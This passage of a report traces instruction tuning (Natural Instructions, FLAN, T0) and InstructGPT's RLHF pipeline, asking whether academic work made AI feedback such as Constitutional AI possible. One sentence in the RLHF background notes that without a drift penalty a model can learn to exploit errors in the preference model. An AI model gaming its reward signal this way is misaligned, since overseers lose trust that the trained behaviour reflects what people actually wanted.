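# Instruction Tuning, Model-Generated Training Data and the Origins of AI Feedback

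## Background: training stages, AI feedback and the claim to be tested

AI feedback consists of critiques, revisions, scores and preference labels that a language model writes and developers use to train a language model, sometimes the same one. People used to do this work, reading a chatbot's answers and marking the better ones. For example, a chatbot might draft two replies to a question about getting red wine out of a cotton shirt, one recommending a cold rinse and the other a hot wash, which tends to set the stain. A second model picks the cold rinse, and the developers train the chatbot to give more replies like that one.

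The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic published in December 2022. It uses a short list of written principles to guide the critiques and the choices. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes training a harmless assistant "without any human labels identifying harmful outputs". This seems to require a model that can criticise an answer when told to, and whose output is good enough to train on. Academic machine-learning researchers were working on both abilities in 2021 and 2022, so it is natural to credit them with making AI feedback possible. Whether they deserve the credit depends partly on the history and partly on what each stage of training does to a model.

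### What each stage of training changes

A pretrained model, or base model, is trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a huge body of text. It responds to any prompt, including an instruction, by producing a likely continuation. Lambert (2026) gives an example in the chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy and never mention Paris. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, gave another example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If you ask OpenAI's base model GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might turn to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is predicting what would come next on a random web page.

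A base model may still have some idea which answer goes with which question. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model given an instruction assigns a higher probability to the right response than to a good response to a different instruction. The base version of Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, did so 80.4% of the time, and the version trained to follow instructions did so 77.4% of the time. The base model had therefore already learned the link between instruction and answer, but the right answer was less likely than some other continuation, such as another question. OpenAI had interpreted its own work similarly in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), writing that its training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. That training used less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining.

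Few-shot prompting draws on those abilities without any training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, into the model's input, followed by a final case with the answer missing. To continue the pattern, the model has to do the task. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change, so the effect lasts only while the examples are in the input. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with a task description but no examples (zero-shot), 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The examples help partly by showing what format the answer should take. Brown and colleagues point out that even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash wouldn't know exactly what to put in it.

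Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Developers collect prompts with good responses and continue training the model to predict tokens, using the same loss as in pretraining but usually counting only the response tokens. Formally, they minimise the average of −log p(response | instruction) over the dataset. When the dataset covers many tasks, each stated as an instruction, this is called instruction tuning. The goal is for the model to also follow instructions for tasks outside the training set. FLAN and T0, both from 2021, did this with existing academic datasets.

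Fine-tuning of this kind teaches by imitation, so somebody has to write each good answer, and the model never learns which of two passable answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds that comparison. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by hired labelers. Labelers then ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and the team used these rankings to train a preference model (they call it a reward model), which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, r. Finally, the language model generated responses to new prompts, and the team adjusted its weights to raise the scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Without a constraint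 like this, a model can learn to exploit errors in the preference model instead of writing better answers.

The loss for the preference model is short. For each pair in which somebody marked one response as better,

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. As Lambert shows, the formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the gap between their scores, so adding 10 to both scores leaves the probability the same. If the preference model gives the cold rinse a score of 2 and the hot wash a score of 1, the gap is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31 (using natural logarithms). With the scores the wrong way round, the gap is −1, σ(−1) is about 0.27, and the loss rises to about 1.31. Training adjusts the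 scores to reduce the loss, and adjusts them more for pairs that the model has the wrong way round.

OpenAI's labelers liked plain GPT-3 least, followed by GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt, then the fine-tuned model, and they liked the RLHF model, InstructGPT, most. At the largest model size, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to the few-shot version 71% of the time. The test prompts probably favoured InstructGPT because they came from people already using an earlier version of it, but Ouyang and colleagues saw little change in the results on prompts that customers had written for plain GPT-3.

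The term "base model" no longer means what it did in 2020. For the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence added instruction data midway through training. Before any of the usual post-training, the largest model scored 92.1 on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit constraints. The fully trained Qwen 3.5 scored 91.5. A 2026 base model that follows instructions is therefore weak evidence of what next-token prediction on ordinary text can do. Models from the GPT-3 period and models with documented training data are better evidence. Hewitt and colleagues repeated their experiments on OLMo-7B because its makers had not deliberately put instruction data into pretraining, and the results were similar.

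### Putting a model in the judge's seat

The preference-model loss does not depend on who marked the better response, so a developer can replace the human labeler with a language model and keep the same loss, preference model and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper introduced the term reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) for RLHF in which a model makes some or all of the comparisons.

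In the simplest set-up, which Lambert describes, the developer gives the judging model the prompt, a written principle and two responses labelled A and B. The input ends with "The answer is:", and the developer checks whether A or B has the higher probability as the next token. More recent judges usually write out their reasoning before they choose. Developers use AI labels largely because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than one cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. A model's mistakes therefore tend to repeat across a dataset, while people's mistakes partly cancel out.

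The A-or-B version deserves attention because the judge outputs only one token, and every base model is trained to predict the next token. Writing a critique, or using one to revise an answer, looks more demanding.

### The claim in three premises

Written out, the case for crediting academic machine learning has three parts:

1. AI feedback methods need a model that follows instructions.
2. They need a model that can produce usable training data.
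3. Academic machine learning supplied both abilities.

Lambert comes close to asserting the first premise when he writes that without basic instruction following, most of the pipelines in his book, from collecting preference data to reinforcement learning, "cannot be performed". *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), an early relative of Constitutional AI, has a model rewrite its own answer in response to a written comment, a method that draws on "the ability of pretrained LMs to follow instructions". The paper cites T0, FLAN and InstructGPT for that ability, which looks like good support for the first premise and some support for the third. But it also cites the 2019 paper on GPT-2, a plain pretrained model, so even researchers who relied on instruction following didn't treat it as something that only instruction tuning could provide.

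The word "usable" is the problem in the second premise. Lambert dates reliable synthetic data and reliable judging by models to GPT-4-class models, and he counts GPT-3.5-Turbo among those that weren't good enough. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three months after Constitutional AI. Yet in the same book, he calls Constitutional AI the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. I don't think these statements contradict each other, but he can't be applying the same standard in both.

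A model may be good enough to pick the less harmful of two replies well before it is good enough to write a mathematics course, so the premise has to specify the kind of data and its purpose.

The third premise is about supply, and it could fail even if the other two hold, because an AI lab might have built both abilities itself. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT credits "techniques developed through our alignment research" and mentions FLAN and T0 as related work on academic datasets. This is a company's account of its own product and doesn't settle who influenced whom, but it does show that by January 2022 instruction-following models were available from more than one source. The premise may also be right about one ability and wrong about the other, since the two have separate histories.

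### Three senses of "prerequisite"

"Prerequisite" has at least three meanings, so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether one piece of work was a prerequisite for another. A strict prerequisite is something the method cannot work without. A practical prerequisite is something without which the method works badly, or only with a much larger model. A historical prerequisite is something the inventors drew on, whether or not they had to.

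Hewitt and colleagues tested whether instruction following requires training on instructions paired with responses. They took 1,030 such pairs, deleted the instructions, and trained Llama-2-7B on the responses alone. With a language model as judge, this model won 43.3% of head-to-head comparisons with a normally instruction-tuned copy, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untouched base model won 2.4%. Combining the base model's predictions with three hand-written rules raised its win rate to 24.4% without any fine-tuning. The rules make the response gradually more likely to end, penalise repetition, and shift the probabilities of 15 words. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports a similar finding to the response-only result, using both human and automatic evaluation.

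Paired data is not strictly a prerequisite, but it is mildly one in practice, since the model that had the pairs still won more often than not. Historically, it was a prerequisite for InstructGPT, whose training began with about 13,000 prompts for which labelers supplied demonstrations. The 2024 result doesn't change that, because nobody at OpenAI could have acted on it in 2021.

The senses also call for different evidence. One base model that can do the task refutes a strict claim. A practical claim needs a comparison at matched size, ideally at several sizes. A historical claim relies on dates, citations and the movements of people. This is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, because researchers borrow ideas without citing them and cite papers they never used.

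### Two loose labels

The author lists suggest that "academic" and "alignment community" do not describe two separate groups. Eight people who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, including Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Amanda Askell, were at Anthropic a year and a half later and co-wrote *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). The GPT-3 paper lists Johns Hopkins University among Kaplan's affiliations. The InstructGPT paper describes the work as a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team, and it appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main academic conferences in machine learning. A Stanford research group lists *Constitutional AI* among its publications.

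In this report, "academic ML" means research published for the general machine-learning field by universities, non-profit institutes and mainstream industry research groups. "The alignment community" means researchers whose stated aim is to make advanced AI do what people intend, including the founding safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Where the two overlap, this report classifies work by the team's stated aim, not by venue. FLAN therefore counts as academic ML although it came from Google, and InstructGPT counts as alignment work although it was published at NeurIPS. GPT-3 is hard to classify because its paper is about performance on standard language tasks, but many of its authors went on to work on alignment. Both communities built on it.

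## Instruction tuning on existing datasets: Natural Instructions, FLAN and T0

Academic work on instruction following started with existing datasets. Researchers had spent years building labelled datasets for separate tasks, such as translation, summarisation and spotting paraphrases, and they reused these for instruction tuning.

Ordinary multi-task training also combines many datasets, but the model is tested on new examples of the same tasks. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) express the difference in notation in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*. A normal supervised model learns M(x) = y, where x is an input and y is the right output for one task. An instruction-tuned model learns M(I, x) = y, where I is the instruction, and at test time I describes an unfamiliar task. The model has no labelled examples of that task, so it has to rely on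 I and on what it learned in pretraining.

The formats are easiest to compare on a single item. In natural language inference, or entailment, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Mara was in Norway on Friday" follows from "Mara flew from Oslo to Lisbon on Friday". Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, compare three ways of giving such an item to a model:

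- Google's T5, which trained on many tasks at once, gets the two sentences with a short tag naming the dataset. The tag means nothing to a model that hasn't trained on that dataset.
- GPT-3 gets something that looks like text from its pretraining data, with the first sentence followed by "question:", the second sentence, "true or false?" and "answer:". The likeliest next word is then the answer.
- FLAN, the instruction-tuned model that the paper introduces, gets the question as one might put it to a person: does the first sentence entail the second?

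Base models handle the third format badly. When Wei and colleagues asked their base model to translate "The dog runs." into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". The model scored near zero in this format on most tasks that required free-text answers.

### Instructions written for crowdworkers

Much of the field's labelled data came from "turkers", people who do small paid jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) gave those jobs to GPT-2, the 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor of GPT-3. They adapted the written instructions for three well-known datasets and asked the model to produce new examples, such as questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. Depending on the dataset, 0.2%, 0.4% or 4.2% of its outputs were acceptable, even though graders ignored any nonsense after a valid answer. On a much simpler job, writing the nth word of a sentence,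 GPT-2 was right 2% of the time. It often continued the text instead of following the instructions. Given a list of news highlights and told to write questions about them, it added more highlights in about a quarter of the outputs that Efrat and Levy examined. They had applied for access to GPT-3 but not received it, so their result is weak evidence about models of that size.

Mishra and colleagues built Natural Instructions from the instructions that researchers had written for crowdworkers on nine datasets. They split these into 61 small tasks with 193,000 examples. The tasks include writing questions, writing deliberately wrong answers, making small edits to a text and verifying answers. An entry can contain a definition of the task, things to avoid, and good and bad examples with reasons. The dataset was a first step towards training a model to do the crowdworkers' job of producing examples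 and labels for training, which language models later did in AI feedback.

Natural Instructions trained BART, a model with only 140 million parameters, on 49 of its tasks and tested it on the other 12. Scores are in ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between a model's output and a reference answer. BART scored 13 when trained and tested without instructions, and 32 with them. Adding training tasks helped only the version with instructions. Separate BART models, each trained directly on one task, averaged 66, so there was still plenty of room for improvement.

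Mishra and colleagues also report that BART outscored GPT-3, which is over a thousand times larger, by 32 to 24. But the ranking reversed when they removed the negative examples from the instructions, with GPT-3 scoring 44 and BART 35. They also used an OpenAI engine called "davinci-instruct", so their GPT-3 may not have been the plain pretrained model.

The results behind the average varied widely by type of task. On classification, full instructions raised BART's score from 0 to 52. On verification, the category closest to judging, BART scored 7 with and without them, and GPT-3 scored 11. Mishra and colleagues suspect that verification was too unlike the other tasks. These results aren't encouraging about judging, but they are weak evidence because the dataset had only two verification tasks.

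### FLAN: design

Google's FLAN, from September 2021, applied the idea to a model about a thousand times larger than BART. It started from LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter base model that Google had pretrained on web pages, code, dialogue and Wikipedia. Wei and colleagues gathered 62 public datasets and sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task, such as entailment, translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis. They wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset. Most described the original task in different words, but up to three reversed it, so a dataset for classifying film reviews also yielded requests to write a review.

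In an entailment dataset, the item about Mara is a row with two sentences and a label. A template turns the row into this:

> Mara flew from Oslo to Lisbon on Friday.
>
> Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "Mara was in Norway on Friday"?
>
> OPTIONS:
> - yes
> - no

The target is "yes", and training uses the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning.

The OPTIONS suffix lists the answers a model can use. Without it, a model that favours a positive answer may spread its probability over many phrasings ("certainly", "that's right"), leaving "yes" less likely than "no". The model's answer would then be misclassified as negative, because researchers usually compare only the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

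Training took about 60 hours on 128 Google TPU cores and used fewer than 2% as many steps as pretraining. The team capped each dataset at 30,000 examples so that the largest ones wouldn't dominate.

Wei and colleagues made the test stricter by withholding groups of related datasets rather than a single dataset. To test performance on entailment, they removed all seven entailment datasets from training, along with the paraphrase datasets, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is so close to entailment. They repeated the process for each of the other clusters they tested, so "FLAN" refers to several models, each trained with a different group of datasets left out.

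### FLAN: results and ablations

Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. These counts use the template that worked best for FLAN on a separate development set. Comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT better isolates the effect of instruction tuning, because the two models differ only in that training. The FLAN scores below are averages over templates, and LaMDA-PT was given GPT-3-style prompts because it couldn't handle instructions.

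| Zero-shot task | LaMDA-PT | FLAN |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (OpenBookQA, accuracy) | 41.8 | 77.4 |
| Translation, French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 35.5 |
| Marking answers right or wrong (MultiRC, F1) | 60.0 | 74.5 |
| Entailment (RTE, accuracy) | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Yes/no questions on a passage (BoolQ, accuracy) | 81.0 | 80.2 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag, accuracy) | 57.0 | 56.4 |
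| Working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande, accuracy) | 68.3 | 67.3 |

Instruction tuning doesn't help on HellaSwag and Winogrande. In both, the model completes a text, which it already learned to do in pretraining, so an instruction adds almost nothing. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven such tasks. The translation gain also needs a caveat, because LaMDA-PT reached 34.7 with five worked examples in the prompt.

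Wei and colleagues then found that adding clusters to the training mixture kept improving performance on unseen tasks, except when they added the sentiment cluster. Performance was still rising when they ran out of clusters to add. Using more datasets per cluster also helped, but to their surprise, writing more templates per dataset made almost no difference.

"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced FLAN, tests instruction tuning on models of five sizes. On unseen tasks, the two largest (68 and 137 billion parameters) improved, while those with 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse. The paper suggests that a small model uses up its capacity learning the forty or so training tasks and has none left for learning to follow instructions in general, but it doesn't test this explanation.

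The last ablation tests whether the instructions themselves improve performance, or whether training on many tasks is enough. One version of the model was trained on only inputs and outputs, so a translation example contained "The dog runs." and the French sentence, with no indication that the task was translation. Another version was trained with the task and dataset name before each input. On four held-out clusters, FLAN averaged 55.2, the version with only inputs and outputs 37.3, and the version with names 46.6.

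Some of that gap could come from a mismatch, since both stripped-down versions were tested in a format they had never trained on. But the version with names scored hardly better (47.0) when the test also used names, so a mismatch can't explain the whole gap. On entailment, however, the version with names beat FLAN, 60.2 to 56.2. Wei and colleagues attribute this largely to one test set with only 56 examples.

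FLAN still failed on some very easy requests. It couldn't return the second word of a sentence, much the same task GPT-2 had failed at, and when told to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question instead.

### T0: a smaller model and more varied prompts

T0 followed in October 2021 from BigScience, a large open collaboration. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) started with an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, an encoder-decoder model in which one part reads the input and another writes the output. The model had been pretrained to fill in missing pieces of text, then trained more briefly on ordinary next-token prediction.

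Thirty-six people at 24 institutions wrote the prompts in response to an open call, and the public collection grew to 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. The organisers encouraged variety. One prompt for detecting paraphrases has the user pose as an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether two questions can be merged. Some prompts reverse the task, such as by asking for a plausible question to fit a given answer.

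The team held out four kinds of task at once, including entailment, and trained a single model on the rest. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. The T0 scores are medians over all the prompts for a dataset, whereas GPT-3's published scores come from one prompt each. This difference matters because GPT-3 was sensitive to wording. The team tested GPT-3 with ten prompts on one entailment dataset. It scored 58.8% with the prompt its makers had used but about 53% with the others, which is close to chance.

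FLAN's and T0's results differ on two points. The first is model size. T0's method helped a model with only 3 billion parameters, well inside the range where FLAN's did harm, so FLAN's threshold can't be a general minimum size for instruction following. Sanh and colleagues suggest that T5's pretraining and their more varied prompts explain the difference, but they didn't separate the effects of the two. The second point is the number of prompts per dataset. Adding prompts usually improved T0's scores, although even one per dataset gave a large gain over the base model.

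T0 was also influential because the team released the models, the prompts and the tool used to write the prompts. A university group could therefore study an instruction-tuned model directly.

### More tasks in 2022

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) expanded Natural Instructions from 61 tasks to 1,616, covering 76 types of task and 55 languages. The 88 contributors, some of them students doing a class project, submitted tasks that reviewers typically sent back four to six times. The team trained Tk-Instruct, another 11-billion-parameter T5 model, on 757 English tasks and tested it on 119 tasks of other types.

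Tk-Instruct beat the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 ROUGE-L points. Unlike FLAN and T0, it had to write its answers freely rather than rank a list of options, though its input normally included a definition and two worked examples. The test also suited it, because ROUGE-L rewards answers that resemble the reference, and Tk-Instruct had trained on hundreds of datasets with references in the same style. Ouyang and colleagues found that, on requests from OpenAI's customers, labelers preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 trained on the FLAN and T0 data.

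Google combined the collections to train Flan-T5, released in autumn 2022, shortly before Constitutional AI. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue, lists 1,836 fine-tuning tasks for Flan-T5, from sources that include the T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions data, plus examples with written-out reasoning. The models ranged from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and anyone could download them.

### Do these models read the instruction?

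Good scores on unseen tasks may mean that a model reads the instruction and does what it asks, or that it has learned something simpler, such as which kinds of answer usually follow which kinds of input. Albert Webson, one of T0's lead authors, also co-wrote an early challenge to the first interpretation, and the T0 paper makes no claim about why its prompts work.

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for entailment. Some were proper instructions, while others put an irrelevant remark between the two sentences, such as a tip about boiling bonito flakes, or asked for a different task, such as saying whether the text was sports news. When the 3-billion-parameter T0 learned entailment from a few examples, it did as well with the irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions, regardless of the exact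 number of examples. Someone who understands instructions should do best with the proper ones.

T0++, the variant trained on the most datasets, was a partial exception. With no examples, it did significantly better on proper instructions than on any other category. Even so, it scored 78% on entailment when the question in the template was whether the second sentence was grammatically correct, the same as with one of the proper instructions. If it had been judging grammar, it would have scored 52.7%, because all the sentences were grammatical.

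The choice of answer words had a larger effect than the instruction. In one test on a smaller model, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered median accuracy by 22.2 percentage points. Replacing them with arbitrary words such as "cat" and "dog" also made learning much slower, even when the instruction was clear.

All of this rests on an assumption about how people would behave, which Webson and Pavlick hadn't tested. They had found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72% when the only "instruction" was a complaint about inflections in English. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested people with the same prompt in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, and they scored 79%, though on easier items. It still seems that when the instruction is useless, people also guess that they should compare the two sentences, so a model that does the same isn't showing any special failure to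 understand.

The results were different for misleading instructions, which the researchers tested on items where the instructed task and the entailment task had opposite answers. In one, a passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female a doe, and the second sentence calls a female rabbit a buck. The answer is yes if the question is whether the two texts share many similar words, but no if it is whether the second follows from the first. People mostly followed the instruction. T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to do entailment anyway, although T0++ had never trained on entailment. GPT-4 behaved more like the human participants, but erratically. OpenAI has published little about how it trained GPT-4, so outsiders cannot tell whether size, better data or RLHF made the difference.

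In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained a 770-million-parameter Tk-Instruct on simplified task definitions. For classification tasks they kept only the list of allowed labels, and for other tasks they deleted the definition altogether. The model did almost as well as one trained with the full definitions. Much of the apparent progress from instruction tuning came from learning what an answer should look like. Before tuning, only 27% of the model's answers were valid labels, and a single training example per task raised this to 97%. A model with very little instruction tuning scored 43% on the classification tasks, while picking an allowed label at random would score 42.6%.

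The experiment with definitions is weaker than it sounds because each input also contained two worked examples, which may have made the definition unnecessary. Kung and Peng also found that definitions did matter for Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers tuned on a wide range of instructions. Its ROUGE-L score on free-text tasks dropped from 44.4 to 34.8 when Kung and Peng cut down the definitions at test time.

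In 2024, Hewitt and colleagues tested the opposite case by training models on data with almost no variety. Llama-2-7B trained only to write poems from titles won about 23% of comparisons with a normally instruction-tuned copy, almost ten times the base model's rate. When asked for recipes or biographies, it wrote those rather than poems. A copy trained on chess games did no better than the base model, so not all fine-tuning has this effect.

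These findings are reasonably consistent. At small scale, much of what a model learns from instruction tuning is to answer a prompt instead of continuing it, and to put the answer in the right form. The ability to interpret a request seems to come largely from pretraining, as the experiment with responses alone also suggested. FLAN's ablation is the main evidence that the wording of training instructions also matters. The later studies that altered the training data can't refute that result, because they used models of at most 7 billion parameters and FLAN's had 137 billion.

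### What carries over to AI judging

One of FLAN's test tasks, MultiRC, already looks a lot like AI feedback. In one item, the model is given a passage about glaciers, the question of how big they were, and the response "One mile", and must answer yes or no to "Does the response correctly answer the question?" Instruction tuning raised the score on this task from 60.0 to 74.5, with every reading-comprehension dataset left out of the training. So by September 2021, academic-style instruction tuning had produced a model that marked answers better than its base model did, without having practised that type of task. However, it marked them against a passage containing the facts, which is easier than deciding which of two replies is less harmful.

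T0's evaluation also resembles an AI judge in how it selects answers. Sanh and colleagues calculated the probability of each allowed answer and took the highest, just as a developer can compare the probabilities of "A" and "B". Every model gives a valid answer under this method, however bad it is at the task, so a judge of this sort gains nothing from learning the answer format. Kung and Peng found that the format was a large part of what instruction tuning teaches. When they limited T0 to the allowed labels on their classification tasks, its score rose from 34.0% to 51.3%, while random choice scored 42.6%. Only the 8.7-point margin over random choice is useful in a judge. Instruction tuning therefore probably matters less for an A-or-B judge than benchmark gains suggest, and more for a model that has to write something.

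The datasets contained few examples of the kind of writing that AI feedback needs. None of FLAN's twelve clusters covers criticising or revising a draft. Natural Instructions has ten tasks that call for small edits to a text, but full instructions raised BART's score on them only from 33 to 35. GPT-3, without any of this training, scored 60.

Generalising to unseen tasks matters because a written principle is, in effect, a new task. A developer who asks a model to choose the reply less likely to help someone commit a crime usually has no labelled examples of that exact judgement. FLAN and T0 showed that such transfer could work across whole types of task. The rabbit experiment shows how it can fail unnoticed. A judge that strongly favours the more informative reply could ignore a principle about harm and still return well-formed labels, which would be correct whenever that reply was also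 the less harmful one. To check whether the judge is applying the principle, a developer needs pairs in which the more informative reply is the more harmful one.

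## Instruction following from human feedback: InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistants

FLAN and T0 took their instructions from existing research datasets. OpenAI and Anthropic instead used requests that people made in their own words, and paid workers to write or compare the responses.

### The first InstructGPT, January 2021

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through its API, a service that lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. To train the model to follow instructions, the company needed examples of instructions, but its customers wrote few of them and mostly gave GPT-3 text to continue. Someone looking for baby names might type "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." and let the model continue the list.

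Ouyang and colleagues therefore had labelers write the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several worked examples, and others matched uses that people had described when applying for API access. Labelers also wrote the responses. OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on this material by supervised fine-tuning, without a preference model or reinforcement learning. OpenAI dates the model's release to January 2021, eight months before FLAN.

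Customers then tried that model in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with models, which displayed a notice that the company might train on what they typed. Their requests provided the missing prompts and became the main source for the models in the 2022 paper. Labelers classified 45.6% of them as requests to generate text (such as a short story about a bear who befriends a seal), 12.4% as open questions and 11.2% as brainstorming. Only 3.5% asked for classification, a staple of the academic collections.

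### Demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning

The 2022 models went through all three stages of RLHF, and each stage had its own set of prompts.

| Training stage | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response |
| Preference model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

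The first row overstates the variety of the demonstrations, because the team often made several prompts from one instruction by swapping the worked examples. The second row understates the number of comparisons. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the preference model overfitted in a single pass, because each response appeared in several pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses worked better.

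About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test labeled the data. Two labelers agreed on the better response about 73% of the time. The preference model predicted the choices of labelers whose data it had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%. It therefore predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward for a response y to a prompt x was

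reward = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here r is the preference model's score, π(y | x) is the probability of the response under the model in training, and π₀(y | x) is its probability under the supervised model. The second term, with β set to 0.02, penalizes drift from the supervised model. If each token of a 100-token response becomes 1.65 times as likely as it was under the supervised model, each adds the logarithm of 1.65, or about 0.5. The total is about 50, so the penalty is about 0.02 × 50 = 1, which would cancel the one-point gap between the cold rinse and the hot wash in the earlier example.

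This penalty didn't prevent all the damage. After reinforcement learning, the largest model scored 24.2 BLEU on translating French into English, down from GPT-3's 38.9. The team raised the score to 34.3 by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates. "InstructGPT" usually means the version trained this way.

Labelers preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. They preferred the small model because it did what they asked, not because it had become more capable in general. On HellaSwag, which tests how well a model chooses the continuation of a passage, it scored 55% and the large GPT-3 scored 78%. A model that judges or criticises answers needs both the ability to follow instructions and the knowledge that the small model lacked.

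InstructGPT also followed some kinds of instruction that were rare in its training data, which was about 96% English. When asked in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more requests for stories, also in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Ouyang and colleagues chose such prompts as illustrations and didn't measure how often the model succeeded. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When they asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories.

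### OpenAI's comparison with FLAN and T0 data

OpenAI also tested whether the academic datasets would have been enough. The team fine-tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN data, which had 1.2 million examples, and another on the T0++ data. T0++ had 96 million examples, so the team sampled 1 million to make the two datasets comparable. They tried different learning rates and saved copies of each model during training. They then used their own preference model to score the copies' responses to a set of customers' prompts, and kept the best copy of each model. Both of these copies had trained on 896,000 examples. The FLAN model's score had levelled off after about 400,000, so more training probably wouldn't have helped.

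Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 version 79 ± 4% of the time in direct comparisons on customers' prompts. They rated both of those versions above plain GPT-3 and about level with GPT-3 given a good few-shot prompt. That prompt came from a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best one. On these requests, fine-tuning on nearly a million academic examples therefore improved GPT-3 about as much as an hour or two of prompt-writing.

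Those percentages reflect two differences, because InstructGPT was trained on different data and also with reinforcement learning. Comparison with the supervised model better isolates the effect of the data. That model was trained on fewer than 13,000 prompts with written responses, with 16 passes through the data. The FLAN version won 29.8% of comparisons against it, and the T0 version won 26.8%. The paper calls them "slightly worse" than the supervised model, which seems to understate the gap. Most of the academic versions' disadvantage was therefore present before reinforcement learning was added.

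Ouyang and colleagues blame the choice of tasks and the narrow range of inputs. Academic datasets favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also think it is hard for public datasets to match the variety of what real users type. Kahn (2022), who covered the launch for Fortune in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, similarly concluded that academic benchmarks may be a poor proxy for what businesses want from the software.

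OpenAI's choice of test prompts may have favored InstructGPT. The prompts came from OpenAI customers who were already using an earlier version of InstructGPT. For most of the project, those customers had come from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees' contacts. OpenAI also trained InstructGPT on prompts from the same source, although from different customers. Labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, but this is little evidence about how it compares with the academic versions.

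The set-up gave the academic versions one advantage, because the team used the preference model to select the checkpoints most likely to please the labelers.

The objection seems right about how far the result generalises. *Super-NaturalInstructions* ran nearly the opposite test, using academic tasks and reference answers, and the much smaller Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT. Each kind of training worked better on requests like those it used. OpenAI's result is good evidence that FLAN and T0 data couldn't have produced the assistant its customers wanted. It is much weaker evidence about AI feedback, where customers' requests aren't the natural test.

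### Anthropic's written prompt

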